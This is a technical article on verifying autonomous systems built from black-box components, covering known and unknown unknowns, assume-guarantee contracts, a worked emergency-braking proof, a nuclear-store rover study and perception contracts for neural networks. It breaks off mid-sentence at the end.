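# Black-box components in autonomous systems: known unknowns, unknown unknowns and what a specification must state

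## Hidden internals, specifications and two kinds of unknown

An autonomous system is a machine that works towards a goal with little human intervention, in surroundings that its designers cannot fully predict or control, such as city traffic. Examples include driverless cars, inspection drones, underwater vehicles and household robots. People set the goal, and the system's software selects the actions. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of autonomy, but *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari et al., 2024) distinguishes it from automation. The paper classes a robot on an assembly line as automated, even if it runs all day without an operator, because the factory controls everything the robot can encounter and engineers can therefore work out its decisions beforehand.

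Engineers build autonomous systems from components: sensors, control units and programs, each with its own inputs, outputs and function. In a car, a camera feeds a perception component, usually a neural network, which estimates the state of the world from the images, including the distance to the vehicle ahead. A planning program uses these estimates to choose a manoeuvre, and a controller operates the brakes and steering. Some of these parts are black-box components, which the system's engineers know only by their inputs, their outputs and a written specification. The engineers must still argue that the whole system is safe. A large literature examines how far such an argument can go, and how much of it still holds when a black-box component fails or behaves in a way its specification does not describe, but these questions remain unsettled.

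### Why engineers cannot look inside

One reason is commercial. Carmakers buy many of their parts from suppliers that need not disclose how those parts work. Burgio, Ferrando and Villani (2024), in *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving*, describe a research vehicle in Modena, Italy, that shows how many parts can be involved. Cameras in the cabin check the driver for drowsiness and distraction, and other cameras on the car cover the road. A third set, on poles in a test area of the city, detects pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, predicts their paths and streams the results to the car over the mobile network. A central control unit combines all this and selects a response, such as a warning to the driver, emergency braking or a more complex manoeuvre. The driver ordinarily stays in control, but the car takes over if the driver is nodding off or a collision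 is close.

The Modena team wrote the driver-monitoring software itself and could open and tune every stage of it, so the software is a white-box component. Burgio and colleagues expect that in industrial vehicles most modules would come from different companies, often as sealed electronic control units. Each module has a speed in frames per second and a nominal accuracy. They ask how to calculate the accuracy of the whole vehicle from such figures, but don't offer a solution. The car is a prototype, and they had not yet applied the methods they recommend to it.

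The other reason, which applies even when nothing is secret, is that a neural network can be a black box to the people who trained it. They can print out every number in it and still be unable to explain why one image of a pedestrian produces a detection and the next does not. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) grades the parts of a physical system by how much engineers know about them. They know a white-box part completely and a grey-box part only roughly, for instance because its parameter values are imprecise. AI modules are fully black-box parts, and the only way to learn about one is to record its inputs and outputs over time. Some researchers aim for more than this. The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic long had the main goal of fully understanding the mechanisms inside neural networks, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability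 team priorities update*, reported in December that over the past year the team had shifted its focus towards research likely to help AI safety within 18 months.

A component can be a black box even to people with full access to its code. The Modena driver monitor's makers had such access, but the stages that assess drowsiness and fatigue are machine-learning models, whose internal workings are hard to interpret.

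### Specifications and the braking example

Verification determines whether a system meets its requirements. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop that Marie Farrell and three colleagues organised, finds that most verification methods, largely regardless of technique, need a specification to check the system against. A specification states what a component or system must do and under which conditions. The report notes that many specifications consist of assumptions and guarantees. Assumptions are conditions on the component's surroundings or inputs, and guarantees state what the component will do whenever those conditions hold. Engineers call a specification in this form a contract, and they can use contracts as the steps of a safety proof.

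Burgio and colleagues observe that once a supplier has documented a component's assumptions and guarantees, the integrator (the company that assembles the parts) can reason about the component in the same way whether its internals are open or hidden. This reasoning depends on each component behaving as documented, so they also want monitors, programs that check during operation whether the stated conditions hold. Monitoring is harder when outputs come with a degree of confidence. If a driver-monitoring component predicts, with some stated confidence, that the driver will fall asleep in five minutes, a monitor cannot simply mark the prediction true or false when it arrives.

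Emergency braking is a convenient small example because errors in both directions do damage. A car that brakes too late hits something, and Rueß and Burton (2022) point out in *Safe AI* that braking at the wrong moment can also cause severe harm. They use emergency braking as their running example too.

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes take 8 m/s off its speed every second. The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration:

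20² / (2 × 8) = 400 / 16 = 25 m.

The brakes may act up to 0.5 s after the car ought to brake, and in that time the car travels up to 10 m further, so it needs 35 m in total. The delay includes the wait for the next camera frame, which at ten frames a second is at most 0.1 s, or 2 m of road.

Its knowledge of the obstacle comes from a black-box detector: a neural network, inside a sealed unit, from an outside supplier. The supplier's specification consists of one promise. In daylight, for any obstacle within 80 m, the distance that the detector reports is within 3 m of the ground truth, the actual value of the quantity that a perception component estimates. If *d* is the true distance and *r* the reported one, then

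if it is daylight and *d* ≤ 80 m, then |*r* − *d*| ≤ 3 m.

The specification's assumptions come before "then" and its guarantees come after. The range looks generous because the car takes 2.25 s to drive the 45 m between 80 m and 35 m from the obstacle, which gives the detector about 22 frames to find it before braking has to start.

The specification for the car as a whole is that it stops before it reaches the obstacle. This too holds only under assumptions, including that the car drives no faster than 20 m/s and that the road allows the brakes to deliver their full 8 m/s². Assumptions like these describe the operating conditions, the circumstances in which a system or component is designed to work. The road-vehicle industry calls these conditions the operational design domain. Leahy and colleagues cite a definition that includes weather, geography, time of day and features of the road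 or traffic.

Two more terms, invariant and fallback controller, apply to the whole car. An invariant is a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every step. Engineers use invariants to prove that a system never becomes unsafe. Rueß and Burton state the aim of emergency braking in terms of *S*, the set of situations known to be safe, and EB(*S*), the set of situations that emergency braking can produce from them. The system is safe if EB(*S*) ⊆ *S*, which means that braking never takes the car out of *S*. A fallback controller is a simpler controller that takes over when the main one can no longer be relied on. In the braking car, it might only slow the car at dusk and return control to the driver.

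### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

The braking car's engineers know that the next report may be wrong and by how much at most, but they do not know what the actual error will be. Failing to think of an event at all would be a different kind of ignorance. The popular names for these two conditions come from Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, who was answering a question on 12 February 2002 about the lack of evidence that Iraq had supplied weapons to terrorists. He distinguished "known unknowns", the things people know they do not know, from "unknown unknowns", in his words "the ones we don't know we don't know".

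Engineers had used terms like these for decades before Rumsfeld. In 1968 Hudson Drake of the aerospace company North American Rockwell wrote that defence contractors had to deal with known unknowns and "unanticipated unknowns". In the same year Lieutenant General William Bunker divided the technical problems of new weapons into known unknowns and unknown unknowns, and the industry soon shortened the second term to "unk-unks". The term was common at NASA, and Rumsfeld recalled that he had first heard a version of the phrase from a former head of that agency. The metal fatigue that caused crashes of de Havilland Comet airliners in the 1950s is an aviation example of an unknown unknown.

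In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight separated risk, which is "a quantity susceptible of measurement", from uncertainty, which no one can measure. The detector's known unknowns include both. Engineers can treat the distance error as a risk because they can drive the car round a test track and count how often the error exceeds 2 m. The possibility that a vandal will put a sticker over the lens is an uncertainty in Knight's sense, because engineers can name it but have no figures from which to derive its probability. No one can assign a probability to an unknown unknown, because no one has thought to list it.

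The popular phrases "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" are hard to turn into definitions that an engineer can apply, and the literature contains two approaches. Leahy and colleagues base their definition on awareness. For them, unknown unknowns are features of the real environment that no one anticipated or understood while designing and validating the system. They add that designers cannot model what they do not know about and have to rely on expectations of what could happen.

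Beggs and Tucker (2014), in *Analogue-digital systems with modes of physical behaviour*, define the two kinds of unknown partly by whether software exists to handle them. A known unknown is an event that the designers knew might happen, whose approximate form they knew, and for which handling software exists. An unknown unknown is an event that they did not expect and for which they have no software. Their example of a known unknown involves a driverless racing car. Another car joins the race after the start, which is unexpected at that moment, but the designers have provided for extra cars and the program only has to fill in the details.

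A running program can sometimes apply this definition, which is an advantage. Beggs and Tucker split the racing car's behaviour into modes, such as driving on open track, driving close to other cars, or driving with faulty instruments. The software scores each mode between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the present situation. If no mode reaches a set threshold, the designers have not given the car an adequate description of its situation. A problem can also show up when two modes both score well but the designers never considered that they might apply together. In Beggs and Tucker's example, a military aircraft picks up a radar contact, and the data fit a hostile plane and a civilian one equally well. The designers had considered each possibility but made no provision for both fitting at once.

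The definition depends on two tests, whether a situation was expected and whether the system handles it, but names only two of the four possible results. In the braking example, the supplier wrote "daylight" into the specification, so someone expected darkness. If no program in the car checks the light, nightfall is expected but unhandled, and Beggs and Tucker have no term for that case. They also have no term for an object that no one imagined but that the ordinary obstacle software can handle.

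Awareness seems the better test for reasoning from a specification, because a specification records what its writers had in mind when they wrote it, whereas any update can add or remove the software that handles an event. A known unknown is then a quantity or event that the specification names but whose value or occurrence is uncertain. The detector's error is one, and so is nightfall, whether or not the car can deal with it. An unknown unknown is an event that the specification's writers did not conceive of, so they wrote no statement with it in mind.

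### Unspecified is not the same as unforeseen

Unspecified behaviour is behaviour that the specification doesn't cover, either because nobody thought of it or, often, because it was left out deliberately. The braking car's supplier knows that obstacles exist beyond 80 m but has made no promise about them, perhaps because distant objects fill too few pixels or because it wants to be free to change the software. At 100 m the detector may report 100 m, 300 m or nothing at all without violating the specification.

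A more worrying gap is that the supplier's promise covers only obstacles that exist and sets no limit on false detections. A detector could report an obstacle at 20 m on a clear road, making the car brake hard with a lorry behind it, and still meet its specification. The text does not show whether the supplier left this open deliberately or forgot it, so an integrator who needs to know has to ask.

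Conversely, a broad clause can cover an event that no one imagined. Suppose a sofa falls off a van onto the road. The supplier never thought about sofas, but it promised to detect "any obstacle within 80 m", so the required behaviour is specified even though the event was unforeseen. If the detector was trained only on vehicles and people, it may well miss the sofa, and the supplier will then have broken a guarantee on which the integrator's whole argument relied. If the clause had been limited to "vehicles and pedestrians", the supplier would not have broken its guarantee. The car would have been no safer, but the integrator would have known that it was responsible for handling obstacles such as sofas.

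An assumption in a specification settles who is responsible for a bad value, but it does not remove the value. Beggs and Tucker give the example of a sensor that produces a reading on a very hot day, when its specification states that it should be used at cooler temperatures. The caveat, they remark, "keeps the sensor engineers in the clear", but the system still has that reading to work with.

Rueß and Burton argue that no amount of care can close all these gaps for machines in open surroundings. Designers cannot define the desired behaviour for every possible set of conditions, and the surroundings change over time, creating conditions that no one considered during design. They call the resulting difference between what people intended a system to do and what they specified the "semantic gap". The phantom obstacle is one such gap, since no one intends a car to brake when nothing is there.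 Learned components make the problem worse, because their developers often specify them by examples that pair an input with the output it should produce. Read strictly, such a specification covers only those inputs and leaves open what the network should do with any other image. Rueß and Burton note that a trained network may even get its own training examples wrong. Training therefore does not establish the supplier's limit of 3 m, and someone has to do so separately.

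### Between known and unknown, and known to whom

A well-designed program, like a broad clause, can cover an event that no one foresaw. On this ground, Garlan (2021), in *The Unknown Unknowns are not Totally Unknown*, calls the division into known unknowns and unknown unknowns "too crude". Garlan considers whether unanticipated change is the hardest problem for self-adaptive systems, which alter their own behaviour when circumstances change. Garlan argues that, for most such systems, there are some changes that the system cannot handle directly, through "first-order" adaptation, but that engineers can equip it to handle through "second-order" adaptation. No one has prepared a response to such a change in advance, but the system can still deal with it.

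The racing car has something close to what Garlan has in mind, though Beggs and Tucker do not describe it in those terms. Its software compares the speedometer reading with the rate at which trackside objects move past. If the two plainly disagree, the car slows, avoids the other cars and stops on the grass. The designers did not need to foresee every way a speedometer can fail, because even a fault no one had imagined would stop the car if it caused such a disagreement. Garlan's point seems right for such faults, but it does not extend to a fault that upsets both measurements in the same way, which the comparison would miss.

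Something is always unknown to a particular person or system. *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* (Madala and Do, 2021) considers the standpoints of the engineers and safety analysts, the vehicle, and a single machine-learning model within it. Madala and Do object that safety standards tend to be read only from the engineers' standpoint, including ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard that sorts driving scenarios into known and unknown ones. Pedestrians are unknown to a model trained only to recognise traffic signs, but the vehicle can have another model that recognises them. A pedestrian in a reflective costume may be an unknown unknown to engineers who never considered such clothing. Madala and Do also use a fourth category, the unknown known, for knowledge that a person or system has but fails to apply. In their example, the laser scanner detects a pedestrian, the cameras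 do not, and the vehicle drives on because its program gives the cameras priority.

Saying that a model "knows" something is a figure of speech, and it can cause confusion. Madala and Do hold that a road condition the engineers have never heard of remains an unknown unknown for the vehicle and the model too, but also that the model may handle it correctly, because training lets it generalise beyond its examples. These claims are consistent only if "unknown" means that no one provided for the condition, not that the machine gets it wrong. Their cases are constructed and not backed by accident data, but little evidence is needed to conclude that the same event can belong in different categories for different parties.

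In the braking example, suppose the supplier's test drivers have noticed that the detector loses obstacles when a low sun shines into the lens. For the supplier this is a known unknown, an event that will happen at times no one can predict. If the data sheet doesn't mention it, the integrator may not think of it at all. The running car is in a worse position than either, because without a sensor or program that registers glare it cannot distinguish a blinded detector from an empty road. The supplier's guarantee still formally applies, because a low sun counts as daylight.

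Such failures of communication are common, according to Browning's *Looking in the right places to identify “unknown unknowns” in projects*. Many, perhaps most, of the surprises that people call unknown unknowns were knowable in advance. Investigations of catastrophes such as space shuttle disasters and train derailments commonly find that someone on the project had the crucial knowledge but that it never reached the people in charge. Browning writes about projects in general, but a sealed component creates the same conditions by design, since it puts a company boundary between the people who know the part and those who depend on it.

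Asking the supplier helps only if the supplier has an answer. If a company has kept its design secret, a fuller data sheet or a contractual right to ask questions can turn the integrator's unknown unknown into a known unknown. But a network may find a pedestrian in one frame and lose the same pedestrian in the next, and Madala and Do count the cause of such a lapse among the engineers' own unknown unknowns. The supplier can report that it happens and how often it happened in tests, but may be unable to explain it.

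## Proving a system safe from what its components promise

An integrator who cannot find out why a detector stops detecting a pedestrian can still try to prove that the components' contracts together imply the requirement on the whole system. Showing that each component satisfies its contract is a separate task, and for a black box it is the harder of the two.

The idea of a contract comes from programming. Floyd-Hoare logic describes a piece of code by a condition that must hold before it runs and one that will hold afterwards, and Bertrand Meyer later popularised a version of this as "design by contract". *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) brings the many later versions under one general theory. The motive is partly commercial. One recurring reason companies have to send work back and forth along a supply chain is that nobody fully described the conditions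 in which the part would have to work. The description might omit failure rates, for instance, or interference from other parts that share the same resources.

### Contracts as sets of behaviours

A contract is a pair (*A*, *G*) of sets of behaviours, where *A* holds the assumptions and *G* the guarantees. For the braking car's detector, let a behaviour be one camera frame, described by the light, the true distance *d* to the obstacle and the reported distance *r*. Then *A* contains every frame with daylight and an obstacle at *d* ≤ 80 m, and *G* contains every frame in which |*r* − *d*| ≤ 3 m. A component satisfies the contract if each of its behaviours in *A* is also in *G*. A detector that reports 500 m for a wall 10 m away at night still satisfies the contract, because that frame is outside *A*.

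The supplier's promise depends on what counts as a behaviour. If a behaviour were a whole drive, and *A* contained only drives entirely in daylight, one minute of dusk would put the drive outside *A*. The supplier would have promised nothing about any of its frames, including those from midday.

Theorists usually add to *G* every behaviour that lies outside *A*, and call the result a saturated contract. Its meaning is the same, since the component was free to do anything in those cases, but saturated contracts are easier to compare. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) uses this form to define refinement. A contract (*A*₂, *G*₂) refines (*A*₁, *G*₁) if

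*A*₂ ⊇ *A*₁ and *G*₂ ⊆ *G*₁.

The new contract assumes no more than the old one and guarantees at least as much. Any component that satisfies the new contract therefore also satisfies the old one, so the integrator can swap components without changing the proof.

Suppose three suppliers offer replacements for the detector. The first promises an error of at most 2 m, by day or night, at distances up to 100 m, and its contract refines the original. The second promises at most 3 m by day and 5 m by night, up to 80 m. This contract is also a refinement, because the original allowed any error at night, but both contracts must be saturated before they are compared, or the 5 m makes the new guarantee look weaker. The third supplier promises at most 1 m, but only by day and only up to 60 m, so its contract assumes more than the original and is not a refinement. The car might well be safe with this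 detector, since it starts to brake at a distance well under 60 m, but the integrator would have to redo the proof to find out.

Benveniste and colleagues define a contract more generally, as a set of correct implementations together with a set of legal environments. Under this definition, an assumption also obliges whoever installs the component to meet it. A dark road is not a legal environment for the detector, so an integrator who lets the car drive on one has misused the detector.

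### Combining contracts

Suppose the controller and brakes together have a contract of their own. It assumes a speed of at most 20 m/s, a road with enough grip, and a reported distance that exceeds the true one by no more than 3 m. It guarantees that the car stops before the obstacle. To combine two saturated contracts, engineers take

*G* = *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂

*A* = (*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂) ∪ (everything outside *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂).

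The combined guarantee is that both components' guarantees hold. The combined assumption starts as both components' assumptions, and the second term then removes any that one component guarantees for the other. If the detector keeps its contract, a daylight frame cannot have an error above 3 m, so the controller's assumption about the error is no longer needed. The combined contract requires only daylight, range, speed and grip from the surroundings. *Pacti* (2023) presents a software tool that does such calculations automatically for contracts written as linear inequalities, such as *r* − *d* ≤ 3.

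Circular assumptions need more care. A car's nose dips when it brakes hard, which tilts the camera. Suppose the detector's supplier promises accuracy only while the car is not braking hard, and the controller's maker promises no hard braking on a clear road only while the detector is accurate. Each guarantee would establish the other's assumption, but together they do not rule out either fault on a clear road. If the detector misreports and the car brakes hard in the same frame, both assumptions are false and neither company has broken its contract.

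Circular reasoning about components can be sound when each step depends only on an earlier one. If the detector's accuracy in one frame depends only on the braking in the frame before, and the car starts without braking hard, then the first report is accurate, so the controller does not brake hard, so the second report is accurate, and so on. The absence of both faults is then an invariant. *A Contract Framework for Reasoning about Safety and Progress* (Ben-Hafaiedh, Graf and Quinton, 2010) gives a condition under which engineers may use circular reasoning to check refinement.

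### The braking car

The braking car needs up to 35 m to stop, including 25 m of braking and up to 10 m covered in the 0.5 s before the brakes act. Its controller has access only to the reported distance, not the true one, so its rule is to brake fully as soon as the reported distance is 38 m or less.

By the detector's contract, *r* is at most *d* + 3. Hence

if *r* > 38, then *d* ≥ *r* − 3 > 35.

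The invariant is therefore that, in every frame, either the controller has ordered full braking or the obstacle is more than 35 m away. In the last frame before the controller orders braking, the obstacle is more than 35 m away. The controller gives the order in the next frame, at most 0.1 s later. The car has moved at most 2 m by then, so more than 33 m remain. It travels at most another 8 m during the other 0.4 s of delay, which leaves more than the 25 m that the brakes need, so the car stops in time.

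A threshold of 37 m would be too low. The detector could report slightly more than 37 m when the obstacle is slightly more than 34 m away, and the brakes might then not act until the obstacle is barely 24 m away. The car would hit the obstacle at up to 4 m/s, about 14 km/h. The drawback of the 38 m threshold is that the car will sometimes brake when the obstacle is still 41 m away.

The proof used all of these assumptions:

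- It is daylight.
- The obstacle stands still, and it is already in the car's path when the car is 35 m away. A crate that falls off a lorry 20 m ahead is outside the proof.
- The road is level and has enough grip for a deceleration of 8 m/s², and the brakes are in a condition to deliver it.
- The car is travelling at 20 m/s or less and does not speed up before the brakes act.
- A frame arrives at least every 0.1 s, and the brakes act within 0.4 s of it. That time includes the network's processing of the image.
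- The controller orders full braking at every report of 38 m or less.
- Supplier and integrator measure distance from the same point. If one measures from a camera behind the windscreen and the other from the bumper, the car can lose more than a metre.
- The detector keeps its contract.

The 80 m range is missing from the list because the proof relies on the detector only once the obstacle is 35 m away or less. The proof also doesn't need the half of the 3 m promise that limits how far a report can fall short of the true distance. Reports that are too short make the car brake early, which may endanger the traffic behind but cannot make the car hit the obstacle. Benveniste and colleagues expect contracts to be most valuable at this stage, when companies write down their requirements. The point about the bumper suggests why, since it is easy to overlook until someone asks what *d* means.

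### A rover in a nuclear store

Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, apply this kind of reasoning to the software of a whole robot. They work with the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework in which a robot's software consists of separate programs, known as nodes, that exchange messages. Each node has a contract in first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists". If *i* stands for a node's inputs and *o* for its outputs, the contract means

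*A*(*i*) ⇒ ◇*G*(*o*),

where ◇ is read "eventually". When the inputs satisfy the assumption, the node will at some point produce outputs that satisfy the guarantee.

Inference rules then combine the nodes' contracts. For nodes in a chain, the engineer shows that each node's guarantee implies the next node's assumption. Then, if the first node's assumption holds, the last node's guarantee will eventually hold. Other rules cover loops, nodes that feed several others, and nodes with several inputs from other nodes. The team applies the rules by hand and excludes contracts that depend on each other in a circle.

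A guarantee that something will "eventually" happen sets no deadline. That may be enough for a rover with plenty of time to finish its task, but a car could satisfy the guarantee by braking after a collision. Luckcuck and colleagues leave exact timing to a later stage of development.

Their main example is a simulated Jackal, a small wheeled rover that must inspect 12 points in a nuclear waste store and head for the exit if it encounters dangerous radiation. The team reduced the rover's software to four nodes and checked each in a different way.

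| Node | Guarantee in its contract | How the team checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, which chooses the next action | Inspect the points in order; go to the exit if radiation is orange or red | Model checking |
| Radiation sensor | Classify readings below 120 as green, from 120 to below 250 as orange, and the rest as red | Proof by hand |
| Localisation | Output exactly one estimated position | Code review |
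| Navigation | Report arrival when the estimated position matches the destination | 47 simulated drives |

Only the agent and the radiation sensor have proofs, and the sensor's proof concerns a short model program. For the agent, the team used a model checker, a program that explores every state the software can reach. They found a gap in their translation of the contract into a formula. The agent's "inspect" action does not name a point, so an agent that skipped point 4 could satisfy the formula by inspecting point 5. They added a version of the formula that refers to the agent's record of which points it has inspected. They also wrote a second agent in another language, Dafny, and proved that its algorithm meets the same contract, so that a developer could substitute one agent for the other.

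The experiment supports only the claim that navigation usually meets its tolerance. The rover stopped 21.4 cm from its goal on average, within the team's tolerance of 25 cm, so they concluded that the node meets its contract. But the worst run ended 43 cm away. The reported standard deviation of 4 mm cannot be right, since that run alone would put the true figure above 3 cm.

Localisation raises a different problem because its contract requires a single estimated position, not a correct one. A node that always reported the same position would satisfy it. Navigation then compares this estimate with the destination. The team used the contracts of navigation, the radiation sensor and the agent to derive that the agent's guarantee will eventually hold if the rover has a unique estimated position and the radiation reading is not negative. The derivation is sound, but it does not establish that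 the rover is ever physically at the point it reports inspecting.

As a safeguard, the team's tool generates monitors from the contracts, which engineers write in a purpose-built notation, the ROS Contract Language. In simulation, the monitors slowed the rover negligibly. They check only guarantees. Luckcuck and colleagues argue that this is mostly enough, because one node's assumption is usually another node's guarantee, but they accept that assumptions about the outside world may need their own monitors. Without those, a monitor can detect a broken guarantee but not whether the software or the surroundings caused it. For the braking car, even the guarantee cannot be checked, because checking |*r* − *d*| ≤ 3 requires the value of *d*, and the car would not need the detector if that value were available.

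### Working back from the requirement

Rules that start from the components produce whatever property the contracts imply, which may fall short of what the engineers wanted. Luckcuck and colleagues applied their rules to a second rover. An earlier project had started from the requirement that this rover's battery must never run out, and had proved that the rover met it. The new rules established only that the rover recharges fully when it has to.

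When a component has no usable specification, engineers can start from the requirement and work out what the component would have to do. *Model-checking Driven Black-box Testing Algorithms for Systems with Unspecified Components* (Xie and Dang, 2004) gives a way to do this automatically. Even a supplier's thorough tests may not include the system in which the component is eventually used. The paper cites the Ariane 5 rocket, which exploded on its first flight in 1996 after its developers reused software from Ariane 4 without testing it substantially in the new rocket.

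The method splits the system into a host, whose every state the engineers know, and a closed component that they can only run. A model checker searches the host for all the exchanges with the component that could affect the requirement. Sometimes no tests are needed, because the search shows that the host meets the requirement without the component's help or cannot meet it whatever the component does. Otherwise, the search produces a condition on the component, expressed as a graph of inputs and the outputs that should follow. The system meets its requirement exactly when the component meets this condition, so no weaker condition would be enough. The algorithm then follows the paths of the graph, feeds the component the inputs and compares its outputs with those in the graph.

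Finite tests can settle even requirements about the indefinite future, such as that the system will keep returning to a certain state. The method assumes that the component has at most *m* internal states and always reacts the same way from the same state. If the system returns often enough, the component must eventually be in a state it has been in before, and the same loop can then repeat for ever. According to Xie and Dang's preliminary analysis, the longest test for such a requirement grows in proportion to *nm*², where *n* is the number of states in the host.

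The same reasoning, done by hand, gives a weak condition for the braking car's detector. At 20 m/s and with the longest delay, the detector only has to report 38 m or less in at least one frame while the obstacle is still more than 33 m away, provided the controller keeps braking until the car stops. A detector could be wrong by 20 m at a distance of 60 m and still meet this condition. So could one that always reports 30 m, although it would keep the car from driving at all. The condition is only as good as the requirement it is derived from, so the engineers would also have to require that the car not brake on a clear road.

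Xie and Dang's method can supply this condition for perception components such as the detector, but testing them exhaustively against it is impossible. The test needs a component that can be reset and has a known bound, *m*, on its number of states. A network that treats each image separately fits very well, because it has no memory and so *m* is 1. But the algorithm tries the possible inputs at each step, and a one-megapixel colour image with 256 levels per colour can take 256 to the power of three million different values.

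Engineers can also do the derivation with contracts alone. *Decomposing Specifications Using the Quotient of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* describes an operation, the quotient, that finds the most permissive contract that a missing part may have, which leaves the part's maker as much freedom as possible. According to the paper, industry generally handles this problem with heuristics.

### What the proof leaves to testing

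All these proofs are conditional on their assumptions. If someone replaced the braking car's detector with a random number generator and kept the data sheet, every line of the 38 m proof would still be valid, but the conclusion would fail because the last assumption on the list would be false. The proof does not show whether that assumption is true, and a more rigorous proof would not show it either. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) formalises contract theory in Coq, a program that checks proofs step by step. This protects against errors in the theory but provides no evidence about whether a camera meets its specification.

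The proof isolates what must be tested, so tests of the detector can concentrate on one inequality, in daylight, in the last few metres before the car must brake. Without the proof, the integrator would have to test the whole car at every speed, on every surface and with every kind of obstacle. The brakes and the delay need their own tests, but these don't involve the network. When the supplier delivers a new version of the network, only the detector tests have to be repeated. This seems to me the best reason to write contracts for black boxes.

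The proof isolates exactly what must be tested only if the list of assumptions is complete, and it cannot show that the list is complete. It treats *d* as a number, so no step would have failed if nobody had thought about the bumper. Unknown unknowns can enter the same way. What the proof isolates may also be the hardest thing in the car to test, because "any obstacle" in "daylight" covers sofas, reflective costumes and a low sun.

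Practice lags behind the theory. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, published in June 2026 and based on a workshop held two years earlier, describes contracts between the different kinds of components in an autonomous system as essential but "still underdeveloped". Its roadmap places specification languages for such contracts 10 to 20 years away. The workshop's four organisers also co-wrote the rover study, so they almost certainly know the existing languages, but they find that none can express the uncertainty peculiar to autonomous systems.

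The workshop also left open how to combine different kinds of evidence, and even how engineers can be sure that different techniques verify the same property. In the rover's case, a model-checked agent, a reviewed localiser and a navigator with 47 test drives do not obviously add up to any particular degree of confidence in the whole system. The report recommends that developers attach contracts to perception and machine-learning components, stating their assumptions, operating ranges and confidence. But it also lists the correctness of a computer-vision system among the properties that existing specification languages do not capture.

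## Bounding the error of a learned perception component

Existing specification languages cannot express the correctness of a vision network because nobody can state which images show an obstacle at 35 m and which show one at 36 m. In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues similarly point out that engineers can easily require a car to stay in its lane but cannot define a lane by the brightness of pixels. The image also depends on light, weather and the road surface in ways that engineers only partly understand, so Hsieh and colleagues see no sense in attempting mathematical proofs about the camera.

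Engineers can prove some properties of a network without knowing what its images show. One is local robustness, which means that small changes to the pixels of a given image change the output only slightly. But a locally robust network can still be wrong, for example if it reports 60 m for an obstacle at 30 m and still reports 60 m after small changes to the pixels.

In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) define a perception contract as a relation between the ground truth and the network's estimate, with no reference to the image. The braking car's supplier promised such a relation, |*r* − *d*| ≤ 3, but chose the 3 m itself. Astorga and colleagues instead derive the permitted error from how much the rest of the system can tolerate, which may vary with the situation.

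Sayan Mitra, a co-author, calls this error band the "known unknowns" in Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*. The article compares it to a speedometer that is never wrong by more than 5 mph. A driver who keeps the reading 5 mph below the limit will not speed, even without knowing the error at any given moment.

### Errors that the system can tolerate

Engineers first assume that perception is perfect. They write a mathematical model of the surroundings, give the controller the true values, and prove an invariant that implies safety. They then work out which wrong estimates would preserve that invariant. An estimate preserves the invariant in a given state if the controller, acting on that estimate, leaves the system in a state where the invariant still holds. A perception contract is a condition on pairs of true and estimated values. It accepts a pair only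 if the estimate preserves the invariant whatever the rest of the system's state.

The braking car's invariant requires full braking once the obstacle is 35 m away or less, and its controller brakes at any report of up to 38 m. If the obstacle is more than 35 m away, any report preserves the invariant, and if it is nearer, only a report of at most 38 m does. The most permissive contract is therefore

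if *d* ≤ 35, then *r* ≤ 38.

When the true distance is 35 m, the contract allows the reported distance to be up to 3 m too long. At 20 m it allows an excess of up to 18 m, and beyond 35 m it allows any reported distance. The supplier's promise implies this contract.

The main theorem of Astorga and colleagues states that the real system is safe if four conditions hold:

- The model of the surroundings can reproduce everything that the real surroundings do.
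- With perfect perception, the system in this model satisfies an invariant that implies safety.
- The perception contract accepts only estimates that preserve the invariant.
- In every state that the real system can reach, the network's estimate satisfies the contract.

The proof is by induction. The invariant holds when the system starts. If it holds after some number of steps, the next estimate satisfies the contract, so the controller's response preserves the invariant. The surroundings then change in a way the model can reproduce, and no change in the model breaks the invariant. The invariant therefore holds after the next step too, and so on for as long as the system runs.

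Engineers can prove the second and third conditions, which are mathematical, but the first and fourth are claims about the world. Astorga and colleagues say that no one can prove the fourth because no one has a formal description of the surroundings and the camera, so they propose to test it on images for which the true values are known. Quanta Magazine writes that Mitra's team proved the safety of lane tracking and automated landing, but Mitra makes a narrower claim in the article, that the team can offer a statistical guarantee about whether a given network stays within the bounds.

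### Searching for a contract

The braking car's contract fits on one line because the controller compares a single number with a threshold. Most controllers are more complicated, and Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write contracts for them by hand. The most permissive contract may also be too complex for any simple logic to express, so their program, Perceptor, looks for a simpler one that still accepts the harmless errors the network makes in practice. If the contract didn't have to accept those errors, the search would be trivial, because a contract that accepted no estimates would meet the definition.

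The program alternates between a learner and a solver:

1. It runs the network on images with known true values. The solver labels each pair of true and estimated values as harmless or harmful, depending on whether the estimate preserves the invariant.
2. The learner builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on sums and differences of the values, that classifies every labelled pair correctly.
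3. The solver searches for a pair that the tree accepts but that would break the invariant.
4. If it finds such a counterexample, the program adds it to the harmful pairs and the learner builds a new tree. If there is none, the tree is the contract.

The solver, Gurobi, approximates trigonometric functions and sometimes returns false counterexamples, which the tree already rejects. A second solver, Z3, filters these out. If Gurobi finds only false counterexamples, Perceptor accepts the contract, although Astorga and colleagues concede that the contract is then technically unproved.

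They tried the method on a simulated electric car that follows a lane 4 m wide. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in each camera image, and further software estimates the car's distance from the centre line and its heading relative to the lane. A standard steering rule turns these two estimates into a steering angle every 0.05 s. If *y* is the true distance from the centre line in metres and *θ* the true heading in radians, the invariant uses the quantity

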